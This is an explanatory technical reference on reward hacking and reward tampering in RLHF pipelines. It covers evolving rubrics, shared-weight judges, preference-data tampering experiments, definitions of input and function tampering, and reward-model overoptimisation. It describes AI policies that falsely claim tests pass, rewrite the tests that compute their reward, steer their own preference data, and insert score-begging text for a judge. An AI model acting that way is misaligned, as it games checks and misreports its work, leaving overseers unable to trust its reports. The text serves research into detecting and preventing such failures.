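A fixed rubric is as safe as a frozen reward model, but developers increasingly revise rubrics during training. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) explains that fixed rubrics can be incomplete or become obsolete as the policy changes. Its method draws new criteria from comparisons of responses during training and gains up to 8 percentage points over training with human-written rubrics alone.

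Whether the gradient can reward influence over the revision depends on when the revision happens. In *MetaRubric* (2026), the rubric stays fixed within each stage of training. Between stages, the method shifts weight towards the groups of criteria that the policy fails most often and clarifies ambiguous wording. The policy's mistakes therefore change the rubric, but no output gets credit for the change, and the change works against a policy that keeps making the same mistakes. Stages can be as short as those in EvoLM, a comparison method in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026), which alternates between 50 steps of training the policy and 50 steps of training the rubric.

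*RARE* (2026) revises the rubric within a training step. The policy writes a group of responses to a query, and a judge scores each one on several criteria. If a criterion no longer separates the responses, the method replaces it with one that checks a remaining difference in quality, and the judge rescores the same responses before the policy updates. The outputs therefore affect which function scores them. Suppose four answers all get full marks for citing a source, and the replacement criterion checks whether the source supports the claim. An answer that passes the new check while the others fail it gains reward from the revision, as the designers intend. The gradient would also favour an answer that somehow steered the revision towards a criterion that only it could meet.

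In a conversation, a reply can influence how later replies are scored. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a policy to give emotional support. At each turn, a separate generator writes a scoring rubric from the dialogue. The same rubric applies to every candidate reply at that turn, so no reply can change its own criteria. But a reply can affect what the user says next, and therefore the next turn's rubric. The earlier reply gets credit for any resulting benefit if the training code sums reward over the whole conversation, but not if the code credits each reply only with its own turn's reward.

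When a fixed program writes a rubric from the dialogue, the reward function can be described consistently in two ways. If the function includes the rubric, the policy's earlier replies have changed the function. If the function consists of the generator and judge together, it has stayed the same and received a different input. The choice doesn't affect which behavior is rewarded in training, but two engineers who choose different descriptions will disagree about whether the same pipeline allows function tampering. The first description is more natural here because the implemented reward function includes everything that turns an input into a score. A change still counts as tampering only if it goes beyond what the designers intended.

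Normalisation changes even in pipelines where everything else is fixed. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training method, the policy writes several responses to one prompt, and the code scores each relative to the others:

A_i = ( r_i − mean(r) ) / std(r)

*RewardVerse* (2026) uses this standardisation to train a model that writes rubrics for judging videos. Suppose four responses have raw scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4. The mean is 2.5 and the standard deviation 1.12, so the best response gets 1.34. If the other three had all scored 0, the same response would get 1.73. The policy therefore affects the scale, but it gains nothing by manipulating it, for example by writing three bad answers for every good one. The normalised scores in a group always add up to zero, so the bad answers get negative scores and become less likely. With the other scores held fixed, a response can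 raise its normalised score only by raising its raw score.

The reference model π₀ normally stays fixed for the whole round. Some developers may replace it with a more recent copy of the policy so that training can move further from the starting point. The replacement resets the log ratio, and therefore the KL penalty, to zero for every answer. In effect, the policy's past outputs have changed the scoring, though no single output earned reward for doing so. Repeated replacement can therefore let the policy drift a long way without a large KL penalty in any one stretch of training.

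Ensembles, in which several reward models score each response, raise no new problem if the code always takes a plain average. If the code sets the weights during scoring, however, the response can change them. Suppose two models score a response at 1 and 3, and the code gives three-quarters of the weight to whichever model is more confident. A response that makes the higher-scoring model more confident gets 2.5 instead of the plain average of 2. The gradient reinforces this because the response affects the weights before it gets its score. As with the generated rubric, one could also say that the weighting rule is fixed and the response has exploited it.

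The gradient argument fails outright when the judge shares weights with the policy. The reward is now r_θ(x, y), so the derivative has two terms:

∇_θ J = E[ r_θ(x, y) · ∇_θ log π_θ(y|x) ] + E[ ∇_θ r_θ(x, y) ]

The first term changes which responses the policy writes, while the second changes the judge so that the same responses score higher, which is pure function tampering. Most training code treats scores as plain numbers and so drops the second term, but every update to the policy still changes the judge as a side effect. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* describes RLCER, a method of this kind in which one set of weights both answers questions and writes the rubrics, and training optimises the two roles together.

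The incentive in the second term can also return through the judge's own training. *RewardVerse* identifies a closely related risk in its scorer, which compares a video that people preferred with one they did not. If the scorer trained on the gap between the two scores, it could increase its reward by widening the gap without becoming better calibrated. The method therefore trains the scorer and the rubric writer on different signals. A developer with a shared judge should check what reward the judging role receives, as well as whether the code passes gradients through the judge.

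### Retraining between rounds

After a round of training ends, developers often collect new preferences and train a new reward model. The policy's outputs then become training data for the reward model that will score it in the next round. *RecGPT-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a recommendation system that works this way. An evaluator judges the policy's outputs, those judgements train a reward model, and the reward model trains the policy. The report presents this as a flywheel in which better outputs lead to better rewards.

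In the two-round diagram, a path runs from first-round outputs through the preference data to the second reward model, φ₂, and then to second-round reward. The first-round gradient still contains only φ₁, so it doesn't credit any output for its effect on φ₂. This rules out one incentive to influence φ₂, but first-round outputs can still influence it through the preference data.

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, give exact conditions for when a system can influence the reward function it is learning. They treat the learning process as a rule that takes a complete record of the system's interactions, h, and assigns a probability to each possible reward function R. The process is *unriggable* if the expected reward function

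Σ_h P(h | π) · Σ_R P(R | h) · R

is the same for every policy π, and remains so from any point in the interaction onwards. It is *uninfluenceable*, a stricter condition, if the record is only evidence about the facts that determine the reward function, as feedback is in uninfluenceable reward modelling.

Their example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker, which gives a reward of 10, or a doctor, which gives 1. If the parents are certain to agree, asking either one just reveals the answer, and the process is uninfluenceable. If the mother is certain to say banker and the father doctor, the child chooses a career by choosing a parent, so the process is riggable. If each parent's answer is an independent coin toss, the expected result is the same whichever parent the child asks. That makes the process unriggable, but the parents may disagree, so the child's choice of parent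 can still decide the career.

Riggable processes can produce strange behaviour. Armstrong and colleagues trained an agent on a grid version of the example in which both parents were certain to say doctor. The agent learned to avoid asking them, so it stayed formally undecided between the two careers, and it went straight for the banker's money. It earned 4.9 by its own accounting but −0.1 under the correct reward function.

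Unriggable processes can go wrong too. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is supposed to earn reward for winning. Before the toss, it can swap the two reward functions, one for a white win and one for a black win, so that it earns reward when its opponent wins. Each function is still equally likely, so the process is unriggable, but the agent will make the swap because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

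In another example from Armstrong and colleagues, an agent is told to maximise a reward that someone has written down and sealed in an envelope. The agent cannot influence a reward written an hour ago, but if the reward will be written in an hour's time, the agent can write its own. Preference data collected from other models before training is like the reward already written, and data from the current policy's outputs is closer to the one still to be written. The test for a pipeline is whether the reward model would differ on average if a different policy wrote the responses, with the same prompts and raters. It usually would, if only because a reward model learns most about the kinds of response that raters compare. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. However, their agent optimises its reward over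 the whole period in which it is learning, which an RLHF policy may not do, so a riggable RLHF pipeline does not necessarily reward the policy for rigging it.

In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) demonstrate this kind of influence experimentally in a language model. They define alignment tampering as a model's influence on its own preference data that leads RLHF to reinforce undesired behaviour. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to respond in two ways to prompts containing the words "can you". About half the time it was meant to give a good, safe answer that repeatedly mentioned "AI", and otherwise a poor or harmful answer that did not. GPT-4.1 then ranked four responses to each of 5,120 prompts for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the best and worst of each four became a preference pair.

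When two answers were otherwise similar, GPT-4.1 chose the one without the keyword "AI" 79.4% of the time. Yet in 41.21% of the preference pairs, only the preferred response contained the keyword, compared with 0.12% where only the rejected one did. A survey of 20 people, who each judged 50 prompts, gave similar figures of 36.05% and 1.31%.

The Bradley-Terry loss cannot separate the effect of the keyword from the effect of quality in such pairs. Suppose a reward model gives q points for a good answer and k points for the word "AI". If the better answer always contains the word, the difference in score is always q + k, so q = 2 and k = 0 fit the data as well as q = 1.5 and k = 0.5. But under the second setting, adding "AI" to an otherwise unchanged answer gives it a 62% chance of being preferred over the original. The real reward model scored the "AI" version higher in 76.9% of 1,000 closely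 matched pairs. Four external reward models trained on other data did so in only 12.9% to 30.3% of cases.

Hahm and colleagues then optimised against this reward model. The keyword appeared in 19.4% of the original model's responses across a general set of prompts, most of which did not contain the trigger phrase. Training with PPO, a standard policy-gradient method, raised this to 100%. So did DPO, which trains the policy directly on the preference pairs. Choosing the highest-scoring of 16 responses, with no further training of the policy, raised the rate from 20% to 60%. The same selection method amplified all nine of the other biases that they tested:

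- propaganda for sexism, populism and militarism
- promotion of Tesla, Coca-Cola and Nike
- self-preservation, acquiring resources and improving the model's own reasoning

The trigger phrase was unnecessary. With a model that linked the keyword to quality on all prompts, selecting from 16 responses raised the rate from 45.4% to 97.2%. The increase depended on how strongly the bias was linked to quality. When answers with the keyword were only slightly better, the rate rose from 11.0% to 33.2%, and when answers with and without it were about equally good, the rate did not rise.

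Not all of this increase comes from feedback tampering. The keyword rate also rose when Hahm and colleagues selected responses with the external reward models, which the policy had not influenced and which were biased against the keyword. The answers containing "AI" were much better, so even an accurate scorer would rank them higher. To isolate the effect of the reward model, the researchers used reward models built from the tampered data to train two other models in which the keyword was not linked to quality. The keyword rate rose from 10.0% to 21.4% in one and from 11.0% to 15.0% in the other. These models differ from the original in size and starting point, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the corrupted reward function has an effect and accounts for only part of the original increase.

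The study's main limitation is that the researchers deliberately built the link between bias and quality into the model, which leaves open whether such a link would arise in normal training. The possibility deserves some attention because tampered pairs produced comparable amplification when they made up only 5% of an otherwise ordinary dataset. The researchers also tried to detect tampering by looking for two distinct clusters of responses with different rewards. Their test flagged 50 of 200 prompts for the tampering model and 2 for an ordinary one, but more than half of the flags fell on prompts without the trigger. Repeating the cycle of data collection and training for five rounds eventually slowed the spread of the keyword, but quality also improved more slowly.

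Hahm and colleagues distinguish alignment tampering from reward tampering because the former influences the reward function to reinforce undesired behaviour, not to maximise reward. Under the definition in Everitt and colleagues, though, an agent tampers with its reward function, whatever its purpose, if it influences the function by breaking a condition under which the designers expected the function to become correct. One such condition in RLHF is that the preference data lets the reward model tell quality apart from irrelevant features. In the original experiment, the policy's own outputs break that condition, so the experiment fits the definition of feedback tampering, though it does not show that the policy had an incentive to tamper. The runs with external reward models do not fit the definition, because nothing influenced the reward function.

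### What the policy itself is trying to do

A common objection to talk of incentives is that reinforcement learning need not produce a policy that wants reward. In the gradient formula, the reward is only a multiplier, and it need not appear in the policy's reasoning or input. A policy that has learned to hard-code the answers to a program's tests may have learned only that this is how to finish the task, with no interest in the score. If so, a diagram that ends in a reward node describes something the policy may not care about.

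The objection is right about motives, but the argument for freezing still holds because the gradient formula is the same whether or not the policy represents reward. Everitt and colleagues similarly say they address only outer alignment, which is whether the training process rewards the right things. What goals a trained model ends up with is a separate question, known as inner alignment.

The objection does limit what anyone can conclude about the policy from a missing path. Hahm and colleagues' model changed its future reward function with no apparent aim beyond the habits the researchers had trained into it. A more capable policy might have an aim of its own, such as keeping a certain political view in its answers, and write responses that steer the next round's preferences towards that view. It could do this even if no gradient update in any round reinforced the steering. The objection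 also doesn't show that a policy will never pursue reward. Language models have read about reward and reinforcement learning before RLHF begins, so training could strengthen reasoning about reward if that reasoning happens to produce high-scoring answers. A model's written reasoning would not settle whether it is pursuing reward, since "this should get a higher reward" can be a loose way of saying that an answer is good.

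## Deciding whether optimising text against a fixed reward model is input tampering

When the reward model is frozen, the policy can raise its score only by writing different text. Whether this can count as input tampering depends on what we include in the state of the world and where we say the reward function begins. Everitt and colleagues point out that identifying function tampering in a plain Markov decision process requires first interpreting part of the world as a reward function. Identifying input tampering requires a similar decision about the input.

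Suppose a coding assistant receives a bug report x, changes the code, runs the project's tests and writes a reply y. A frozen reward model takes x and y as input and outputs the score r(x, y). This scoring step fits the formula for observed reward, R(O(S; Θ^O)), in at least three ways.

### Three models of one training step

In the *text-as-task* model, the prompt and reply contain everything that matters. This suits a user who only wants a plain explanation of an error message that the prompt already quotes. The reward model receives the whole text, so the observation function is the identity:

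S = (x, y), O(S) = S, R(O) = r(x, y)

An identity function has no settings, so there is no Θ^O for the policy to change. If the reward model gives a high score to a string of nonsense, the policy has found a state that the reward model overvalues. Everitt and colleagues don't count this as input tampering, because an agent can collect unintended reward by visiting overvalued states without influencing how the input relates to the task. They class it as another kind of gaming. Since the input here contains everything needed for a correct score, this is an adversarial-input failure.

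Ordinary pipeline code can break the assumption that the reward function's input is identical to the policy's output. The input is whatever the reward function receives after truncation and formatting, which may be less than the policy wrote. For example, if the scoring program cuts every reply off after 4,000 tokens, a policy could learn to put its mistakes after the cut.

In the *text-as-report* model, the user wants the bug fixed. Let w be 1 if the fix passes the tests and 0 if it fails. The reward model cannot run the tests and sees only what the reply claims about them. The test result now belongs to the state, and the reply is part of the observation. The part of Θ^O falls to the policy's reporting rule, q(y | w), which gives the probability of each reply after each test result:

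S = w, O = (x, y) with y drawn from q(y | w), R(O) = r(x, y)

Everitt and colleagues define the relation between facts and input, somewhat loosely, by how the input would change if a task-relevant feature were changed at an earlier moment. If a policy reports test results truthfully, turning a passing fix into a failing one changes its reply, whereas a policy that always claims a pass gives the same reply either way. The designers presumably expected some variation, since a reply can be brief or chatty and can admit that a test is still running, but they did not intend a rule that ignores the result. A policy that moves from reporting truthfully to always claiming a pass has therefore tampered with its input, even though it only wrote text.

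This stretches the original definition a little. In the grid world, the agent changes Θ^O with an action, and the fake diamonds then stay on the lens. A single RLHF reply has no such lasting effect, and the reporting rule changes because training updates the policy's weights. One false reply does not establish tampering, since a policy that usually reports accurately can make a mistake. An auditor would have to collect failed fixes and count how many the policy reports as passes.

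The *features-as-input* model draws the boundary inside the reward model. A typical reward model is a language model with a small final layer, so we can write its score as

r(x, y) = v · h(x, y)

where h(x, y) is the list of features that the earlier layers compute from the text and v is the list of weights that the final layer gives them. Nothing in the mathematics stops us from calling v the reward function and h its input. In an invented example, one feature is meant to track whether the reply solves the problem and another whether it is clear, with weights of 1 and 0.4. A nonsense string happens to set both features to 1, so it scores 1.4. The final layer has done its sum correctly on features that wrongly indicate a clear solution. On this account the string corrupted the input, and so does flattery, padding or nearly anything else that the reward model overrates. The exceptions are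 errors in v itself, such as too much weight on a feature that the earlier layers measured accurately.

There is a good reason to reject this boundary. Everitt and colleagues distinguish a reward function from the link between the world and its input on the grounds that the function is easy to query. Developers can run the earlier layers of a reward model on any text, just as they can run the final layer, so both belong to the reward function.

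Everitt and colleagues treat a similar case the same way. When a reward function scores an agent's beliefs and misinterprets some of them, they describe an agent that enters those belief states as gaming the function. The misinterpretation counts as an error in the function. If we treated the interpreting part of the function as part of the input, exploiting the same error would become input tampering, and the term would no longer distinguish input tampering from gaming the reward function.

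### The optimised function is the same in all three

The three models give every reply the same score. In the features-as-input model, v · h(x, y) is just another way to write r(x, y). In the text-as-report model, the average score over test results and replies is

Σ_w P(w) Σ_y q(y | w) · r(x, y) = Σ_y π(y | x) · r(x, y)

where P(w) is the chance of each test result and π(y | x) = Σ_w P(w) · q(y | w) is the overall chance of each reply. The right-hand side is the average that the text-as-task model uses. The policy gradient depends on the replies and their scores, so it is the same too. With the same random seed, a run would go through identical updates whichever model its engineers had in mind, and nobody could recover the right description from a log of the training reward.

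An earlier paper, *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), contains a precedent for this. It describes misspecified rewards, faulty sensors, hijacked reward channels and misinterpreted human behaviour with one formula. The observed reward in state s is C_s(Ṙ(s)), where Ṙ is the true reward, between 0 and 1, and C_s is a corruption function that can differ from state to state. If we replace the true reward with 1 − Ṙ(s), and the corruption function with one that reverses this change before applying C_s, every observed reward stays the same. In the paper's example, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and gives it the maximum reward. From its observations alone, the robot cannot rule out that the shower reward is correct and the reward for baking cakes is corrupt.

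Those two decompositions differ in what is valuable, whereas the three models of the coding assistant can be the same in that respect and differ only in what counts as the input. In both cases, choosing between decompositions requires information from outside the reward signal. For RLHF, we need to know what the intended reward depends on. If it depends only on text that the reward model receives, the text-as-task model fits, and a high score for a bad reply is an adversarial-input failure. If it depends on a fact that the reply reports, the text-as-report model fits and input tampering is possible.

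Optimising text against a fixed reward model is input tampering only when it weakens the connection between what the text reports and what happened, beyond the variation the designers allowed for. One training run can produce both input tampering and exploitation of the reward model's errors, for example if the policy learns to claim false passes and also learns a confident tone that the reward model overrates.

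### Where others draw the line

Other researchers have drawn the boundary elsewhere, and not all of them were trying to make the same distinction. In *REALab*, Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) acknowledge that tampering "can be tricky to define precisely", even where intuitions about particular cases are clear. Their simulator stores the reward as the distance between two blocks that the agent can push. Pushing one block falsifies the stored value for a while, and pushing the other falsifies every later value as well. Their formal model describes both with a single corruption function, which can represent wrong feedback but does not distinguish a bad input from a bad evaluation.

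Leo Gao's *Clarifying wireheading terminology* ties input tampering to partial observation. No reward function can distinguish two states of the world that produce the same input, and an agent tampers with the input by giving the function what it would receive in a desirable state. A false claim that the tests pass is input tampering in this sense, because the same reply could accompany a successful fix. Gao would class a nonsense string as specification gaming instead, because no good reply looks like it. He reserves the term "wireheading" for an agent that overwrites the reward signal on its way to the learning algorithm. Everitt and colleagues don't need this separate category, because they count tampering with the reward program's output as function tampering.

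A reward model that reads text receives only partial information about the world even when the policy reports honestly, so partial observation alone is not enough to establish input tampering. The criterion also depends on the boundary between the reward function and its input. If the last-layer features count as the input, a plain misjudgement looks like partial observation, because many different texts can produce the same features.

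Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, offer a more exact rule. They call an action task-focused if it affects the observation only by changing the state:

O(o | s′, a) = O(o | s′)

Here o is the observation, a is the action and s′ is the state after the action. Wireheading means exploiting an action that breaks this equation. The paper's main case is a language model that grades its own answer and receives the grade as its reward, so it chooses the observation directly. The paper proves that if some action always earns the maximum reward of 1, while honest work earns at most some lower amount, an optimal agent will take that action in every state.

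For an ordinary reward model, the result of this rule depends on whether the new state s′ includes the reply. Africa and Ting define the state in their self-grading example as the prompt and the history, without the reply. If we keep that definition for a reward model that reads replies, every reply affects the observation directly, even an honest one, whereas none does if we include the reply in the state. So the rule can't separate false reports from true ones without something like the designers' intended range.

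Stuart Armstrong's *Defining AI wireheading* bases its definition on the size of the measuring system. An agent wireheads if, instead of pursuing its goal, it manipulates a narrow channel that was supposed to measure the goal and no longer does so afterwards. Armstrong's example is an AI tasked with raising air pressure. If it builds a small dome around each barometer and pumps in air, it wireheads. If it fills the atmosphere with carbon dioxide, it has failed its designers in some other way, because it has actually changed the whole atmosphere. Armstrong accepts that some intermediate cases have no clear answer, since the small domes could grow and merge until one covered the planet. He adds that whether an AI is wireheading depends on what its designers wanted. If they wanted high readings, the AI would be doing its job.

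This definition fits the coding assistant well. One sentence about test results is far narrower than working software, so a policy that falsifies the sentence is wireheading. A poem is both the product and the thing being measured, so the policy has no narrower channel to take control of. Flattery and padding resemble teaching to the test, which Armstrong does not count as wireheading except in extreme cases, because teachers drill skills and facts anyway. The nonsense string is harder to classify because it makes the reward model's measurement fail only for that string, and it is unclear under Armstrong's definition whether this counts as taking control of the channel.

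In a comment below Armstrong's post, Tom Everitt said he had moved away from the word "wireheading". He used "reward hacking" for any difference between observed and true reward, and divided it into gaming and tampering, much as the 2021 paper's introduction does. He translated Armstrong's idea as tampering with goal measurement. To apply this translation to the domes, we still have to decide what counts as part of the measurement process. The domes leave the barometers and wires untouched, so they modify the process only if it includes the air around each barometer.

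*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) sorts failures by what the policy exploits. At the feature level, the policy amplifies surface traits such as length or agreement with the user. At the representation level, it takes shortcuts that score as well as real work, such as inventing the reasoning behind an answer. At the evaluator level, it exploits the blind spots of a reward model or judge. At the environment level, it interferes with tests, logs or cameras.

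An engineer can use the scheme to decide which component to inspect, but it does not separate function tampering from input tampering. Rewriting a test can change the reward function and falsifying a log changes its input, yet both sit at the environment level. Wang and colleagues' equivalence classes, which are groups of behaviours that receive the same score, do not separate the two either. Their example is a valid proof and a fabricated argument. If the fabricated argument has a gap on the page, a better judge could find it. But if the argument is sound and the model reached its answer by guessing, the text misrepresents how the model worked, and no judge could tell from the text alone.

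The post *Confusion around the term reward hacking* separates failures by their origin. Misspecified-reward exploitation means earning a high score from the training reward function for behaviour the developers did not want. Task gaming means cheating on a task that the prompt describes, whatever taught the model to do it. A deployed assistant that falsely claims that a test passed is gaming its task, but the claim alone does not show that the model ever exploited a misspecified reward function. Training may never have rewarded such claims, and the model could have picked up the habit elsewhere, for example from documents about reward hacking.

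The table compares four of these schemes. The works themselves do not discuss every case, so most entries are applications of their definitions.

| Case | Everitt and colleagues | Gao | Armstrong | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy claims a pass after every fix | Input tampering | Input tampering | Wireheading | Evaluator level |
| Nonsense string scores highly | Other gaming | Specification gaming | Unclear | Evaluator level |
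| Padded, flattering reply scores highly | Other gaming | Specification gaming | Not wireheading | Feature level |
| Agent rewrites the tests that compute its reward | Function tampering | Function tampering | Wireheading | Environment level |

Everitt and colleagues agree with Gao on all four cases. They disagree about the factory robot with the coloured tape, which the 2019 version of the reward tampering paper counts as input tampering. The robot's behaviour does not fit Gao's description of input tampering, at least if the camera image still shows where the boxes are, because that image differs from the one that correctly placed boxes would produce.

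### A decision procedure

An engineer with a suspicious rise in reward can classify it by asking about the pipeline in this order:

1. Did outputs change the implemented reward function, or the feedback that trains it, in a way the designers did not intend? If so, the failure is reward function tampering.
2. If the function did not change, does its input contain enough to fix the intended reward? If so, the reward model has misjudged something it could see, and the failure is an adversarial-input failure.
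3. If the input does not contain enough, did the outputs alter the link between the facts and the input beyond the intended range? If so, the failure is reward-input tampering. If they only used a gap that was already there, the policy has gamed a blind spot.

The check for changes to the reward function has to cover the time between rounds as well as each round. Hahm and colleagues altered a later reward model entirely through the preference data, so an engineer who compared the reward model's weights at the start and end of each round would have found no change.

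An input passes the *perfect-reader test* for sufficiency if an ideal judge who sees only that input would not be fooled. The test and its name are original to this reference. More exactly, an input is sufficient if every state of the world that could have produced it, given the policy's current behaviour, has the same intended reward. A judge who suspects a lie but cannot tell which replies are lies still fails the test, because it cannot give each reply the score it deserves.

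The result depends on what the ideal judge can do and what it knows. It should have unlimited time to reason, so that the test separates missing information from missing ability, since a real reward model may lack either. Suppose a reply falsely claims that a certain 200-digit number is prime. The digits determine whether the number is prime, so the input is sufficient, and a reward model that accepts the claim has misjudged it, however hard the calculation is.

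The ideal judge's knowledge is harder to specify. A judge must know more than the prompt and the reply to tell whether a cited article exists. A workable rule is to give the judge all general knowledge that stays the same across episodes, and to withhold facts about the current episode that the input does not reveal. The judge would then know whether an old article exists, but would not be told whether the tests passed ten minutes ago. If the input contains the whole project and its tests, the judge can work out the result and a false claim will not fool it, but it probably cannot do this from only a few changed lines.

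We can check whether outputs altered the link between the fact and the input by using the intervention that Everitt and colleagues describe and comparing the policy with one that behaves as intended. If changing the fact would change the input under the intended policy but not under the actual one, the actual policy has altered the link. The lift that never lets its passengers out exploited a gap in its reward without altering the link. Its reward depended only on waiting times, which would not have shown whether people got out even if the lift had worked properly.

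A flaw that existed beforehand is not always a blind spot in this sense. Everitt and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that finds a bug in its satellite receiver and uses it to appear to be at its destination. This is input tampering because the receiver's reading followed the car's position until the car used the bug. Leaving out information can also be input tampering. If the designers expect a reply to list any failed tests and the policy learns to leave them out, a reply without a list no longer indicates that no tests failed.

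The procedure also classifies some borderline cases. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* mentions a model that writes "this response deserves a high score" into its reply to influence the language model that will judge it. The judge's weights and instructions have not changed, and an ideal judge would ignore the sentence, so this is an adversarial-input failure. The factory robot's tape is also an adversarial-input failure, provided the boxes remain visible in the image. The robot hand that only appeared to hold an object is still input tampering, because its position hid the truth from any judge who saw only the image.

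### A false report and a nonsense string compared

A numerical example shows how the two failures differ. Suppose the coding assistant's fixes work with probability 0.6, and that a working fix is worth 1 and a failed one 0. For simplicity, the reward model predicts this value directly, and there is no KL penalty. A reward model trained only on truthful reports learns to score "tests pass" at 1 and "tests fail" at 0.

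Let f be the probability that the policy claims a pass after a failed fix. Its average score is

0.6 · 1 + 0.4 · f

A truthful policy (f = 0) earns 0.6 and a policy that always claims a pass (f = 1) earns 1.0, although the true success rate is 0.6 for both. Each increase in f raises the score, so training can reinforce false claims once the policy occasionally samples them.

The false claims also reduce the reward for improving. If a policy succeeds at rate p and falsely claims a pass on a fraction f of its failures, its average score is p + (1 − p) · f, so raising p by 0.1 adds 0.1 · (1 − f). The gain is 0.1 for a policy that makes no false claims, 0.05 for one that makes them on half its failures, and zero for one that always claims a pass.

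Now suppose the developers collect new replies, check each fix by running the tests, and refit the reward model. A claim of "tests pass" is now true with probability

0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 · f)

If f is 0.5, the refitted model scores the claim at 0.75 and still scores "tests fail" at 0, so lying about a failure still gets a higher score. If f is 1, every reply in the new data claims a pass and 60% of the claims are true, so the refitted model scores them all at 0.6. Its average is now exactly right, but it scores working and broken fixes the same, and no reward model could do better with nothing else in the reply to go on. The refit would not correct even the average if the raters saw only the replies, because they could not tell which claims were false and might keep scoring them all at 1.

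The nonsense string scores 1.4 but is worth 0. It scores higher than even the policy that always claims a pass, so unrestricted optimisation would eventually produce it. A rater can see that the string is worthless just by looking at it. Once the developers add it to the data with a label of 0, the reward model can learn to score it at 0 while still scoring "tests pass" at 1 and "tests fail" at 0, assuming that the reports are still truthful and the reward model can represent the difference.

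| Policy and reward model | Average score | True value | Can the scores tell good fixes from bad? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful reports, original model | 0.6 | 0.6 | Yes |
| Always claims a pass, original model | 1.0 | 0.6 | No |
| Always claims a pass, refitted model | 0.6 | 0.6 | No |
| Nonsense string, original model | 1.4 | 0 | Yes, from truthful reports |
| Nonsense string, refitted model | 0 | 0 | Yes, from truthful reports |

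A standard identity from statistics puts the perfect-reader test into numbers. Let r be the reward model's score, r* the intended reward and m the average intended reward among all the cases that produce the same input. An ideal judge who knows how the policy behaves but cannot see the facts would give the score m. The average squared error then splits into two parts:

E[ (r − r*)² ] = E[ (r − m)² ] + E[ (m − r*)² ]

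The term with r − m is the error from misreading the input, which better training can in principle remove. The term with m − r* is the error from information missing from the input. For the policy that always claims a pass, the original reward model gives r = 1, while m = 0.6. The total error is 0.40, of which 0.16 comes from misreading and 0.24 from missing information. Refitting removes only the 0.16. For the nonsense string, m and r* are both 0, so the error of 1.96 comes entirely from misreading, and refitting can remove all of it.

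The false claim therefore combines the two failures. The original reward model gave such claims too much weight given how the policy had come to behave, and that part of its error is an ordinary mistake about the input. The same weight was not a mistake at the start of training, when every claim of a pass was true and the input was sufficient. A pipeline can pass the perfect-reader test at the start of a run and fail it at the end without any change to its code, so an engineer has to apply the test to the current policy.

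Labelling the nonsense string 0 also fixes only that string and whatever the reward model treats as similar to it. There may be many other nonsense strings that the reward model scores too highly. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to search for such text and found that leading reward models can score it above meaningful reference answers.

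## When the reward model misjudges what it can see

In an adversarial-input failure, the reward model misjudges text that contains everything a competent judge would need. These errors exist before the policy begins training, but they are rare until optimisation makes them common.

### How optimisation selects for errors

A reward model learns from a limited number of comparisons, usually between responses that earlier models wrote. These comparisons constrain its scores for similar text, but its scores for unfamiliar text depend on how the network happens to generalise, so some are too high and others too low. During training, the policy stops writing responses that the reward model underrates and writes those it overrates more often.

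Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out a simple case. Suppose the score is the true quality X plus independent noise Z, and both follow normal distributions with mean zero. Among responses that score s, the average quality is

E[ X | score = s ] = s · Var(X) / ( Var(X) + Var(Z) )

If quality and noise vary equally, responses that score 3 have an average quality of 1.5, because noise accounts for half of the score on average. This is *regressional Goodhart*, one form of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. High scores overstate quality, but average quality still rises with the score.

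Quality can fall if the errors grow as the policy moves away from the reward model's training data. In an invented example, every answer in the preference data has between 100 and 400 words, and each extra hundred words makes an answer one point better. The reward model learns to add a point per hundred words. But beyond 400 words, each extra hundred makes the answer a point worse, so an 800-word answer scores 8 and is worth 0. Gao and colleagues call this *extremal Goodhart* and think it mainly explains the declines in quality they observed.

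Developers can look for such errors by training two reward models on separate halves of the preference data, optimising against one, and checking whether the gains carry over to the other. Lambert's *Over Optimization* describes an experiment by Bai and colleagues in which gains on the first model stopped carrying over to the second after about 150,000 training samples. This check can miss errors that both models share. For example, if both halves of the data contain only short answers, both models may overrate long ones.

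### Measuring the decline with a gold model

Measuring overoptimisation precisely would take a great many human ratings, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model in place of people. This *gold model* was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They then trained smaller *proxy* reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels. Finally, they optimised against a proxy and used the gold model to measure how good the responses really were.

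This design isolates the adversarial-input failure. The gold score depends only on the prompt and response, and the proxy receives both, so its errors can't come from missing information. Gao and colleagues point out that real pipelines have a second source of error, the gap between what labellers choose and what people want. Their example is the robot hand that only appeared to grasp its object.

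They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO, and the other was best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. They measured how far each method had moved from the starting policy by d, the square root of the KL divergence. The gold score, with the starting policy set to zero, followed these formulas:

best-of-n: R(d) = d · (α − β · d)

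reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (α − β · log d)

In both formulas, α determines the early gain and β determines how strongly the curve bends down. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

In the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at d = α / (2β). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, it peaks at 1.0 when d is 2. The KL divergence of best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, so reaching the peak takes about 150 samples. With about 22,000 samples, d is 3 and the gold score has dropped to 0.75, because the extra search has found a response that scores higher under the proxy but lower under the gold model.

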